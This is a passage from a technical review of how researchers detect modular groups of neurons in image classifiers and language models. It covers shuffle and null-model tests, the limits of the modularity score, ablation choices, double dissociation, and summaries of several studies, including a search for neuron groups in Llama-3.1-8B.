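This result also limits what we can conclude from a shuffle test. Random labels have no sub-tasks for a network to divide among its groups, yet the networks that memorised them passed as clearly as the digit classifiers. Passing is therefore evidence that a network has learned something, but not that it has split a task into parts. The comparison is imperfect because the memorising networks trained for longer on fewer images. The experiments also randomised the images as well as the labels, so training on real images with shuffled labels would help to show how much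 of the grouping comes from the images.

### Dependence on the number of groups

Filan and colleagues repeated the shuffle test on pruned networks with several numbers of groups, this time using 320 copies. For MNIST without dropout, the results were:

| Groups | Mean n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 |
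| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 10 of 10 |

None of the 40 networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with or without dropout, passed when their neurons were divided into two groups. The researchers suggest that their findings hold for any number of groups that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

The layered structure probably explains the exception. If every connection in these networks had the same weight, separating the pixels and first hidden layer from all later layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, almost exactly the observed value. Shuffling weights within layers would leave that split intact. The best division into two is therefore likely to be between early and late layers in both the trained network and its shuffled copies, leaving no difference for the test to detect.

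The random-image results also changed between versions of the research. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used four groups and 320 copies. Of the networks that trained for 1,000 passes without learning anything, one in ten without dropout and three in ten with dropout had lower n-cuts than all their copies. The chance of this for any one network is 1 in 321, and the researchers called the result "somewhat ambiguous". The other version used 12 groups and 50 copies, and none of its 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all its copies. The two versions also used different eigenvalue solvers, so the number of groups may not be the only reason the results changed.

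### Scores near zero

A near-zero n-cut, like the ones Filan and colleagues found under the L2 penalty, may describe very little of a network. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, including 11 pairs whose two units connect only to each other. A division into 12 groups can put each pair in its own group and the remaining 978 units in the last. No weights connect different groups, so the n-cut is 0, but the division shows no structure within 98% of the network. The group sizes reveal the problem, as does the effective number of groups, which is 1.17 instead of 12.

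The researchers retrained the networks until such scores disappeared, but they describe no similar selection for the shuffled copies. This biases the comparison towards finding that trained networks have no more structure than their copies. It would have been better to keep each network, remove the small disconnected pieces, cluster the rest, and report the n-cut with and without those pieces. The researchers already leave out single units with no connections, so this would only extend their rule.

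Shuffled copies can break up in the same way. Pruned MNIST networks trained with an L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 10.06, but their shuffled copies averaged 2.72. An L1 penalty leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. In a working network, the large weights have to form paths from the pixels to the outputs, but in a shuffled copy they fall at random and probably create small, almost separate pieces. If so, the copies' low n-cuts are no more meaningful than those of the L2 networks that the researchers rejected.

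### High Q in random graphs

Researchers often treat a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 as evidence of groups. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) still uses 0.3 as a threshold for groups of classes that an image network mistakes for one another. It also reports a high Q in a case where the network made almost no mistakes on its training images, which left hardly anything to group.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004) that random graphs can easily pass this threshold. In their example, each pair of 200 nodes has a 2% chance of being linked, which gives about 400 links. Dividing the nodes at random into seven equal groups would put about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many possible divisions that one typically has about 36 links inside each group, or 63% of all links. Subtracting the expected share of 1/7 gives a Q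 of about 0.49.

The chance term in Q doesn't prevent this because it corrects for the links expected in one given division, while the algorithm searches for the best of all divisions. A fair comparison has to run the same search on random graphs. Guimerà and colleagues also found that Q falls as random graphs become denser, so no single threshold works for all networks. In a similarity matrix, where every pair of units has a score, chance may produce only a low Q, and a value well below 0.3 could be meaningful.

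### Small groups that Q misses

Maximizing Q can also merge groups that are obviously separate. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, describe a ring of 30 groups of five nodes. The nodes within each group are all linked to one another, and a single link joins each group to the next. The correct division has a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888.

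This happens because the number of links expected between two groups shrinks as the network grows. Here, each group's nodes have a total of 22 link ends, out of 660 in the whole graph. By chance we would expect 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73 links between any two groups. Neighbouring groups have one link, more than expected, so joining them raises Q.

In a network with L links, two groups joined by a single link can merge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links. The ring has 330 links, so the limit is about 13, and each group has only 10. Groups with many outside links can merge at much larger sizes, up to L/4 internal links. This could also happen in hidden layers, because their units usually have some similarity to many others. Finding five or six groups in a layer doesn't rule out smaller groups inside them.

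Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend searching within each group for smaller ones. The smaller groups need their own null model, because a random graph can also score well when divided. Another approach adds an adjustable setting to Q that favours larger or smaller groups. But *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection* (Xiang and Hu, 2011) showed that this approach may split large groups before it detects small ones.

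Other scores have a weaker limit or none. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proved which methods have no limit and found few. The map equation scores a division by how briefly a random walk through the graph can be described using that division. Its limit depends only on the links between groups and, according to *Estimating the resolution limit of the map equation in community detection* (2014), is usually orders of magnitude smaller than the limit for Q.

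### Groups without boundaries

A network can pass a comparison with random graphs and still have no distinct groups. For example, 100 units that respond to lines at gradually changing angles could form a ring, with each unit similar to the five nearest units on either side. Dividing the ring into five blocks of 20 keeps 85% of the links inside blocks, compared with 20% expected by chance, so Q is 0.65. The approximate formula of Guimerà and colleagues gives a Q of only about 0.27 for a random graph with as many links.

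The units do have a structure, but the boundaries between the blocks are arbitrary. Moving every boundary by ten units gives the same modularity Q, even though the adjusted Rand index between the two divisions is only 0.35. Repeating the clustering from different random starts and comparing the memberships would reveal this.

We can also check whether a method finds groups that we know are there. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* ran community detection on recurrent networks trained to separate two chosen groups of neurons, without telling the algorithm which neurons were in which group. The detected groups matched the chosen ones with an average score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.02 in networks trained without the separation penalty. The scores behind the 0.93 average had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the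 match was probably poor in a few networks.

### A checklist

- Train several networks from different random starts, and cluster each one several times. Differences between networks come from training, while differences between runs on one network come from the algorithm. Five networks per condition is a minimum, and *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* used 20. If any networks are left out, give the number and the reason.
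- Try several group counts, such as 4, 7, 10 and 12. If the algorithm chooses the number itself, search again inside each group.
- Use at least two null models. For weights, these could be shuffled copies and untrained networks. For activity, they could be untrained networks and networks trained on shuffled labels. Run the full search on each and report the size of the difference as well as the p-value.
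- Measure how stable the membership is, using the adjusted Rand index between repeated runs. For measures based on activity, also compare groups found from two separate halves of the images.
- Report the distribution of group sizes. One very large group and several tiny ones usually indicate disconnected units, whatever the score.

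## Testing whether a group does a job of its own

A group can pass every statistical check and still have no function. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, gives three reasons why parts of a network might be active together. They may do a job jointly. They may respond to the same input, although the rest of the network could supply most of what each contributes. Or they may all add something that later layers have to cancel, in which case removing them could help. Clustering can't distinguish these cases, so Xu treats a cluster as a hypothesis and tests it by ablation.

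### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

A group is necessary for a task if the network can't do the task without it. It is sufficient if the network can still do the task when the other units in the same layers are turned off. Two groups show a double dissociation if removing group 1 harms task A but not task B, and removing group 2 harms B but not A.

The accuracies below are invented. Each network does two tasks with ten possible answers per task, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. Each network has a hidden layer made up entirely of groups 1 and 2.

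| Network | Task | Intact | Without group 1 | Without group 2 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | A | 95% | 12% | 94% | 10% |
| Separate jobs | B | 95% | 93% | 11% | 10% |
| General damage | A | 95% | 50% | 48% | 10% |
| General damage | B | 95% | 52% | 47% | 10% |
| Redundancy | A | 95% | 94% | 95% | 10% |
| Redundancy | B | 95% | 95% | 94% | 10% |

The network with separate jobs passes the test. Removing group 2 is the same as keeping only group 1, so the 94% also shows that group 1 is sufficient for task A. In the network with general damage, removing either group roughly halves the accuracy on both tasks, so neither group has a job of its own. In the redundant network, either group alone is sufficient for both tasks, so neither is necessary. A researcher who removed one group at a time would conclude that both are useless, just as removing one unit at a time from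 a redundant group makes each unit look useless.

Both halves of a double dissociation matter. If removing group 1 lowers performance on task A to 60% but on task B only to 90%, task A may just be harder, so that any damage to the network affects it more. If removing group 2 then harms B and spares A, the difficulty of A can't explain both results.

Even a double dissociation can mislead, because it shows which task depends on a group but not what the group contributes to that task. Béna and Goodman cite research on brain injuries that found double dissociations can mislead in studies that damage only one part at a time. For example, a network could read two digits with one group that passes on the left image, another that passes on the right image, and a third that recognises both digits. Removing either of the first two groups would harm recognition of only one digit, so both groups would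 pass the test, although neither recognises digits.

### What replaces the missing activations

There are three common ways to switch off a group. Zero ablation sets its activations to zero. Mean ablation sets each unit to its average over a dataset. Resampled ablation gives the group the activations it had on another, randomly chosen input.

The choice can matter more than the group. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of μ and a variance of σ², and a unit in the next layer adds it to its sum with a weight of 1. The mean squared change in that sum is

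- μ² + σ² for zero ablation,
- σ² for mean ablation,
- 2σ² for resampled ablation.

If a unit's activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared change in activation is 26 when the unit is zeroed, 1 when its activation is replaced by the average, and 2 when it is replaced by the activation from another random input. Almost all the disruption from zeroing comes from removing a constant, which the next unit's bias could have supplied. Zeroing can therefore make a group look important even if its activations carry almost no information.

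Mean ablation preserves each unit's average contribution to later layers, but it can create combinations of activations that never occur. Suppose one unit is at 10 whenever another is at 0, and vice versa. If each is active half the time, mean ablation sets both to 5, and later layers may react in ways unrelated to their normal behaviour.

Resampling avoids this within the group if all the replacement values come from the same input, although they may still conflict with the rest of the layer. It also inserts wrong information. If a group encodes which digit is shown, zeroing it may make the network's prediction uncertain, while resampling may produce a confident prediction of another digit, which raises the loss much more. The result also depends on which inputs are drawn, so researchers need to average over many draws. With ten equally common digits, a tenth of the draws show the correct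 digit and may do little harm.

Mean ablation is a sensible default for testing whether a group's variation matters, and zero ablation is suitable for testing the effect of deleting the units. A result that appears under only one of the three methods is weak evidence that the group does a job of its own.

### Important and coherent groups

Hod and colleagues tested whether groups are important and coherent by comparing each one with 19 matched random sets. They derived these two criteria from an ideal modular network, in which the overall task requires every sub-task, only one group performs each sub-task, and no group performs more than one.

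The researchers clustered each network in four ways. They used either weights or correlations between activations, and they clustered either the whole network or one layer at a time. If a cluster spanned several layers, they tested its part in each layer separately. To remove a group, they set all weights into and out of it to zero.

They then ranked each group against its 19 random sets. A group that did more damage than all 19 gets a percentile p of 0.025, and one that did less than all of them gets 0.975. The Fisher statistic combines the n groups of a network:

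F = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ.

F averages 0.98 if the groups are no different from random sets. Top-ranked groups influence it heavily, because each adds 3.69 to the sum while a bottom-ranked group adds only 0.03. If a third of the groups ranked first and the rest ranked last, F would still be 1.25. A high F therefore means that unusually many groups are important, but not necessarily that most are.

To measure the typical group, the researchers calculated 2x/(x + m), where x is the damage from removing the group and m is the average damage from removing one of its random sets. A value of 1 means x and m are equal, and 1.2 means removing the group does 50% more damage. The table gives the range over the four ways of clustering.

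| Network (images) | Importance, F | Importance, relative damage | Coherence by class, F | Coherence by feature, F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.91–1.03 | 1.21–1.36 |
| Small convolutional (MNIST) | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 0.70–0.94 | 1.02–1.10 |
| VGG (CIFAR-10) | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.97–2.12 | 1.00–2.67 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 0.49–0.70 | 1.72–1.90 |
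| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 1.29–1.42 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.92–1.13 | Not tested |

Every network had more highly important groups than chance would produce. But VGG-16 was the only network in which the typical group mattered more than a random set of neurons under all four ways of clustering. In the CIFAR-10 network, the typical group mattered less under all four. One possible reason is that clustering can group inactive or weakly connected neurons together, and removing those groups has almost no effect.

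The opposite bias is also possible, because the random sets match a group's size and layer but not its activity. A group that happens to contain the most active neurons could beat them without having a distinct job. A stricter control would also match average activation.

#### Coherence by class and by feature

To measure coherence by class, the researchers removed a group and subtracted the smallest drop in accuracy on any class from the largest. If accuracy falls by 40 points for images of 7, by 5 points for images of 1, and by amounts in between for the other digits, the score is 35. This is their closest measure to a dissociation, and most groups scored no higher on it than random sets of units. In VGG-16, removing a typical group did more damage than removing a random set, but the damage was more even across classes. This looks more like general damage than the loss of an ability to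 recognise particular classes, though a group could still have a job of its own, such as detecting a texture or shape that many classes share.

Results were better for coherence by feature. The researchers used optimisation to create an image that maximises a group's total activation. If a single image can strongly activate the whole group, the group's neurons probably detect related features. Groups generally scored higher than random sets on this test, and F values were 1.87 to 2.23 for VGG-19, which the researchers tested only with visualisation. But the differences were often modest. In VGG-16, typical scores were about 10% to 15% higher than those of random sets.

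In the CIFAR-10 network, activation-based groups scored about twice as high as random sets. This is partly circular, because neurons in those groups were already known to be active on the same images. The scores of weight-based groups are more informative, because their clustering used no images.

Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, later described image networks as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The 2021 results support the narrower claim that clustering finds some groups worth investigating. Hod and colleagues recommend their method as a screening tool.

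### Five tests on attention heads

Xu ran a similar test on attention heads in language models with about a billion active parameters. Attention heads copy information from earlier words in a text to the current one. The same procedure works for hidden units. Xu recorded how strongly each head focused on any one word in each of 2,000 texts, then clustered heads that tended to focus strongly in the same texts. In the closure test, Xu zeroed the heads in one cluster and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size.

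Some texts were natural, and others were synthetic sequences in which the model had to continue a repeated pattern. A positive change in loss means worse predictions.

| Model and texts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
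| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, natural, group's own texts | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |
| OLMoE, natural, other texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 |

The five heads from OLMo 1B are all in the first layer. Removing all 16 heads in that layer raised the loss by 1.78, and removing only these five raised it slightly more. Xu counts all four tests on OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B as passes, though the one with 25 heads is only a weak pass.

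#### A statistically real group that failed

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of the 64 small networks in each layer. When Xu clustered its heads using all the natural texts, the clusters barely matched the known types of head. Xu then sorted the texts into four sets by the route they took through the model. In one set of 637 texts, the clusters matched the known types with an adjusted Rand index of 0.191. This was 3.05 standard deviations above the average for random divisions of the texts, and none of ten random divisions scored as high.

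Removing a group of 22 heads found by this clustering improved the loss on the set of texts, and improved it even more on texts outside the set. If the group had a job specific to the set, removing it should have had less effect on the other texts. The clustering had found a real statistical pattern, but the test did not show that the group had a job specific to those texts.

Xu also measured accuracy and the logit, or raw score, of the correct next word, and these results make the failure less clear-cut than the loss alone does. On the group's own texts, accuracy barely changed, but the logit fell by 1.52. A fall in the logit counts as damage under Xu's criteria for passing, and Xu considers the logit the most reliable of the three measures.

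However, a raw score isn't meaningful alone. If z is the correct word's score and zᵥ is the score of each word v in the vocabulary, the loss is

L = log Σᵥ exp(zᵥ) − z.

Lowering every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. In Pythia 1B on natural texts, the correct word's score fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term of the loss must have fallen by 2.95. Xu concludes that later layers partly compensate for the missing heads, but a nearly uniform fall in all scores would produce the same pattern. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these heads matter. For OLMoE, neither the loss nor the accuracy shows any sign of damage, so Xu's verdict still seems right.

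#### Limits of the evidence

The paper has a single author. Its comparisons use only five random sets, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Xu reports that the natural-text result for OLMo 1B is 36 standard deviations above the random sets, but acknowledges that this number reflects how little those five sets varied. A researcher testing hidden units could use hundreds of sets, since each needs only another run of the network.

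Xu also used known head types to choose the number of clusters and which cluster to test. The clustering itself didn't use these labels, but the results don't show how well the method would work without them.

In the test with five heads, the intact model predicted the correct word in only 20 texts (1%). Removing the heads reduced this to 5. The heads clearly affect the model's output, but it is hard to say that they perform a task the model almost never succeeds at.

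Finally, Xu only tried zero ablation, and notes that the contrast between OLMoE and the other two models could reverse under a gentler method.

The paper also gives evidence against judging heads by what they attend to. Early in Pythia 1B's training, a set of heads already focused sharply on the previous word, but removing them improved the loss. In OLMo 1B, heads that would later focus on the first word of a text hadn't yet started doing so. Removing them still lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads.

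### Starting from the job

To find the weights that a chosen sub-task needs, Csordás and colleagues take four steps.

1. Train a network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight an on/off switch. The probability that it is on is 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), where l is a trainable number, and it starts at 0.9.
3. Run the network on the sub-task with randomly drawn switches, and adjust each l to reduce the loss. An added penalty, α Σ l, pushes switches off unless the sub-task needs them.
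4. Keep the weights whose switches end with a probability above 0.5. These form the mask.

The switches can only keep or delete a weight, because rescaling weights could give the network a new function. A switch that jumps between off and on has no useful gradient, so the researchers train it using the gradient of a smooth version. They set α by training a mask on the full task, raising α until performance starts to drop, and then reducing it slightly.

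Keeping only the weights in the mask tests whether they are sufficient for the sub-task, and inverting the mask to delete only those weights tests whether they are necessary.

#### Specialisation without reuse

The researchers trained one network to add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input that specified the operation. Another network computed two separate sums, a + b and c + d, using different inputs and outputs for each. Both worked modulo 100, so guessing gives about 1%. The results for feedforward networks were:

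| Weights left in the network | Addition | Multiplication | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the mask for addition or the first sum | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| All except that mask | 13% | 69% | 20% | 94% |
| Only the mask for multiplication or the second sum | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except that mask | 20% | 17% | 92% | 21% |

Addition and multiplication are only partly separate. Each mask is sufficient for its own operation and useless for the other. Deleting the weights for addition leaves multiplication at 69%, but deleting the weights for multiplication lowers addition to 20%. Multiplication uses about 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two operations share many weights near the inputs and outputs.

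The two sums come close to a textbook double dissociation, and in a recurrent network the separation was almost perfect. But both sums require addition, so the network learned the same operation twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to use different weights for different functions, but don't reuse weights when a function occurs again. Whether two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same calculation. A double dissociation can therefore occur between two sets of weights that do the same calculation.

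To check that their method could detect sharing, the researchers copied the input and output weights for one sum to the other, so that the hidden layers could process both identically. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers, so the low overlap in the original network was unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

They found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. They trained the networks on all kinds of command, then trained masks on examples in which "jump" appeared only on its own. The masked networks did poorly on commands that combined "jump" with other words. In one network, the mask had removed almost half the weights leading to the output for "jump". If the network had a general rule for combining commands, the other commands in the examples should have been enough to preserve it.

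#### What a mask can miss

A mask identifies one set of weights that is enough for a task, but there may be others. In another experiment with the two sums, the researchers deleted one sum's weights from the hidden layers only and left the first and last layers intact. The network still got about 90% of answers right on both sums, including the one whose weights they had deleted. This suggests that it had backup routes, which the usual test had also disabled by removing connections in the first and last layers. Whether a set of weights is necessary depends on which other weights remain.

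A mask might also create a function by deleting weights. Earlier work had shown that masks can make even random networks perform some tasks. To check for this, the researchers masked only the early or only the late layers. If the masked layers still worked with the unmasked ones, masking had probably not changed what they compute. Accuracy usually fell only a little. The exception was the large feedforward network that computed two sums, which did much worse with its early layers masked, so its results need more caution.

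#### Weights for a single class

For image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a mask on nine of the ten classes and then tested it on all ten. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a simple convolutional network, and by nearly 100% for some classes in ResNet-110, a much deeper one. Accuracy on the other nine barely changed. Without its airplane-specific weights, the simple network often mistook airplanes for birds or ships, probably because all three tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

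Hod and colleagues found hardly any groups specific to one class, but this doesn't contradict the result from Csordás and colleagues. A filter can serve every class while some of its weights matter for only one, and a test that removes whole filters would miss this. Csordás and colleagues also searched for weights that only one class needs, while Hod and colleagues tested groups that clustering had produced without reference to classes.

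### Two halves with a known boundary

Béna and Goodman avoided the problem of finding groups by building a network from two halves, one for each digit in their parity task. In the 2021 study, the halves had 100 units each, with every possible connection inside a half and a fraction p of the possible connections between halves. The modularity score of this structure is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which is 0 when the halves are fully connected to each other and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between them disappear.

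Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- They froze the trained network and retrained only its final weights to name one of the digits, reading from one half at a time. A specialised half should reveal its own digit but not the other one.
- They trained a mask that kept the 5% of weights most useful for naming one digit, then counted how many of these weights were in each half.
- They compared a half's activations on pairs of inputs that shared one digit and differed in the other. In a specialised half, the activations should stay similar when only the irrelevant digit changes.

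For retraining, the researchers made each half send its output through a layer of only five units, which could carry a digit's identity but little else. Without this layer, even a half with random, untrained weights was enough to identify a digit, because its activations still contained so much of the image.

All three measures rose as the connections between the halves became sparser, but mostly when very few connections remained. Specialisation measured by retraining or correlation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves existed. The mask measure rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35 could therefore have little or no functional specialisation.

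Trained networks are usually much less separated than this. At a Q of 0.49, only about 1% of all connections run between the halves. When Filan and colleagues divided pruned digit classifiers into four groups, about 50% of a group's connection weight ran to other groups. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of connections in a recurrent network and the second is a share of connection weight in a feedforward one. Still, a modest gap between a network's n-cut and that of its shuffled copies is no reason to expect the groups to do separate jobs.

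#### The journal version

The 2025 version of the study used smaller halves, usually with 25 units each, and replaced the mask measure with ablation. Béna and Goodman trained a shared output layer to name the digits from both halves, then switched off one half and measured the loss of accuracy. For each half, they took the difference between its importance for the first digit and its importance for the second, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If these differences are F₀ and F₁, the specialisation of the network is

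F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2.

This measure expresses double dissociation as a single number. It is 1 if each half matters for a different digit, and 0 if both halves matter equally for both digits or favour the same digit to the same extent.

The main result held up. Networks with a Q above 0.4 were still only weakly specialised, and all three measures rose sharply only near the maximum. The researchers also varied other conditions:

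- Specialisation was stronger when units and connections were scarce. If both halves saw both digits, they specialised mainly when each was too small to recognise both alone.
- Giving each half its own digit encouraged specialisation.
- Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising one then mostly revealed the other.

The measures can miss some divisions of labour. When each half had its own output and the more confident output was used as the answer, one half often produced all the answers while the other passed it information. The half producing the answers needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialised, although the two halves clearly had different roles.

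Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single input. When the halves shared many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to exchange signals. If the images were noisy, it kept falling, because each new time step gave the halves more to exchange. When only one digit was visible, both halves specialised in that digit until the other appeared. A group in a recurrent network can therefore pass an ablation test at one time step and fail it at the next, so researchers should test it at several time steps.

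## Finding groups of neurons in language models

The digit classifier has 64 units in each hidden layer and ten possible outputs. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Shilov and colleagues searched for groups, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and its output is one of about 128,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). The neurons form about 105 billion pairs. Storing one four-byte score per pair would take about 420 gigabytes, and calculating a measure like the loss Hessian for every pair would take far too much computation.

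Clustering the weights isn't an easy alternative, because no weight in a transformer joins a neuron directly to a neuron in the next layer. Instead, each layer reads a shared list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it, so a neuron can affect any later layer. The graph that Filan and colleagues cluster therefore has no direct equivalent in a transformer.

A language model also has no fixed list of tasks. Researchers can name a few, such as arithmetic or translation, but the model's neurons may be grouped by different functions. For example, Shilov and colleagues found a group that lowers the probability of the word "fraction", a function few researchers would have thought to test for.

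### A search that starts from texts

Shilov and colleagues therefore began with ten million passages of text. Half came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages, and the researchers added about half a million chosen to include code, quiz questions and other languages. The model predicted the next token of each passage, and every neuron received an attribution score at the last position:

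a = |h × ∂ log p(ŷ | x) / ∂h|.

Here x is the text, ŷ is the token to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next, and h is the neuron's activation. If h is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the score is 0.6. The score is a linear estimate of the effect of ablation, so setting this neuron to zero should lower the log probability of ŷ by about 0.6, which multiplies the probability by about 0.55. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all the neurons, while real ablations would need a separate run for each neuron.

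The researchers checked the scores against 28 neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues (2026) had already identified. These neurons add numbers, and the model reuses them for questions about hours, months and weekdays. The 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average scores on sums included 17 of the 28. For weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 relevant neurons. Forty neurons drawn at random from the layer would usually include none.

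#### Which neurons belong together

The researchers kept only the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and left out the last two layers, where influence seemed to spread over more neurons. This leaves 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs per text. They counted how often each pair appeared together, then turned the count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds what chance would give. If neurons i and j appear on shares pᵢ and pⱼ of N texts, the usual formula for rare neurons is approximately

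z = (count − N pᵢ pⱼ) / √(N pᵢ pⱼ).

Shilov and colleagues kept pairs of neurons that appeared together on at least five texts and had a z-score of at least 8. The z-score accounts for how often two neurons would appear together by chance. For example, if two neurons each appear on 1% of ten million texts, they would share 1,000 texts by chance, so 1,100 shared texts give a z-score of only about 3. If two neurons each appear on 1,000 texts, they would share 0.1 texts by chance, so five shared texts give a z-score of about 15. A raw count would rank the first pair far above the second.

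The correction is incomplete. With this many texts, the common pair reaches a z-score of 8 if its neurons occur together only 25% more often than chance, so a fairly weak association between common neurons can still become an edge.

The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups. It looks for the division with the largest value of

Σ (edge weight inside the group − γ × number of pairs in the group),

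summed over groups. A neuron therefore improves a group only if its average edge to the members exceeds γ. If two neurons each appear on 1,000 texts and meet on 100 of them, their z-score is about 316. The algorithm would pair them at γ = 256 but not at γ = 512. This objective, unlike Q, has no resolution limit.

No single value of γ suits every purpose, so the researchers used six, doubling from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the results. These six kept 99% of the coverage of all 14 values they had compared. The researchers dropped groups of more than 128 neurons, and they removed 17 "always on" neurons from the groups. Each of these neurons ranks in the top five on more than a fifth of all texts.

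#### The three tests

The researchers test each group on new texts where at least one of its neurons ranks in the top five. For each such text, they choose a set of layers and run three ablations in those layers. In each ablation, they set neurons to zero and measure the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction.

| Test | What they switch off in the chosen layers | Result needed to pass |
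|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | Everything except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

If the model originally gives the next token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.7 means that the ablation has cut the token's probability to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 means that it has cut it to about 82%. The layer test is needed because if nothing in a layer matters to a prediction, any group of neurons in that layer would pass the sufficiency test.

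The six neurons that favour vowels after "an" are a clear example of a pass. The full group that contains them passed on 20,339 texts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". The researchers also drew 8,000 texts ending in "an" without first checking whether the group mattered to them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, and removing the other 86,006 in the same layers, gave 0.053. Removing six random neurons made almost no difference.

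Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers, which gave a median of 3.15. Once the six are gone, the remaining neurons in those layers apparently make the prediction worse. This group comes close to a module in the strict sense, because it matters on one kind of text and has little effect on others. The tests don't require this, since a group can pass them even if the texts it matters on have nothing in common.

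### One text in ten

For 10.3% of nearly nine million new texts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. A single group passed across at least four layers together for 8.7% of texts, and across at least twelve for 3.3%. With groups of at most 16 neurons, at least one group still passed in at least one layer for 6.7% of texts.

Shilov and colleagues use "explained" to mean that a group accounts for what certain layers contribute to a prediction. Attention and all the other layers work as usual during the tests, so a text that counts as explained by the one-layer standard may have 31 layers whose contribution remains unexplained.

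Some passes are also due to chance. A group that spans six layers has 21 chances to pass, one for each set of consecutive entries in its list of layers. In a separate run with one million texts, the researchers swapped neurons between groups within each layer, which preserved each group's size and layers and how often each neuron appeared. The shuffled groups covered 2.9% of texts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Groups with the wrong members can therefore achieve close to a third of the coverage, perhaps because a single critical neuron can be enough for a group to pass the one-layer test. The comparison used the one-layer standard, so it does not show how much to subtract from the figures for four and twelve layers.

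The same run compared ways of choosing neurons, and the differences were large.

| How neurons are scored | Texts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × derivative | 9.9% |
| Derivative only | 6.3% |
| Activation only | 2.7% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.9% |

Groups built from the most active neurons did no better than shuffled ones. This is the same difference between upstream and downstream measures, at a much larger scale. A neuron may be strongly active but have little effect on the next word, and a group of such neurons will fail a test that measures that effect.

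#### What the groups do

Another language model classified 5,281 of the groups, all found at γ = 256, by function. Its input for each group was up to 100 texts, with the predictions before and after ablation.

| Kind of job | Example | Share of groups | Share of covered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding down a word | "fraction" | 19.5% | 19.6% |
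| Formatting | Closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | Football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing part of a word | "arch" to "archives" | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | Multiplication | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | A vowel after "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most groups do something small, but the multiplication group is one of the more impressive exceptions. Its 42 neurons, in layers 18 to 21, are also used for division and for converting kilometres to miles. Given the prompt "799 = 17 x", the intact model predicts 47 with certainty. When the group is removed, the model's top prediction is 43.

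Shilov and colleagues treat the labels as illustrations, because automatic descriptions can be wrong or too broad. They suggest that a model develops a small set of neurons for a task when the task is frequent and needs an exact answer, but they haven't tested this. Frequent tasks are also the easiest for the method to find, because it only counts pairs that occur together at least five times.

#### What the search leaves out

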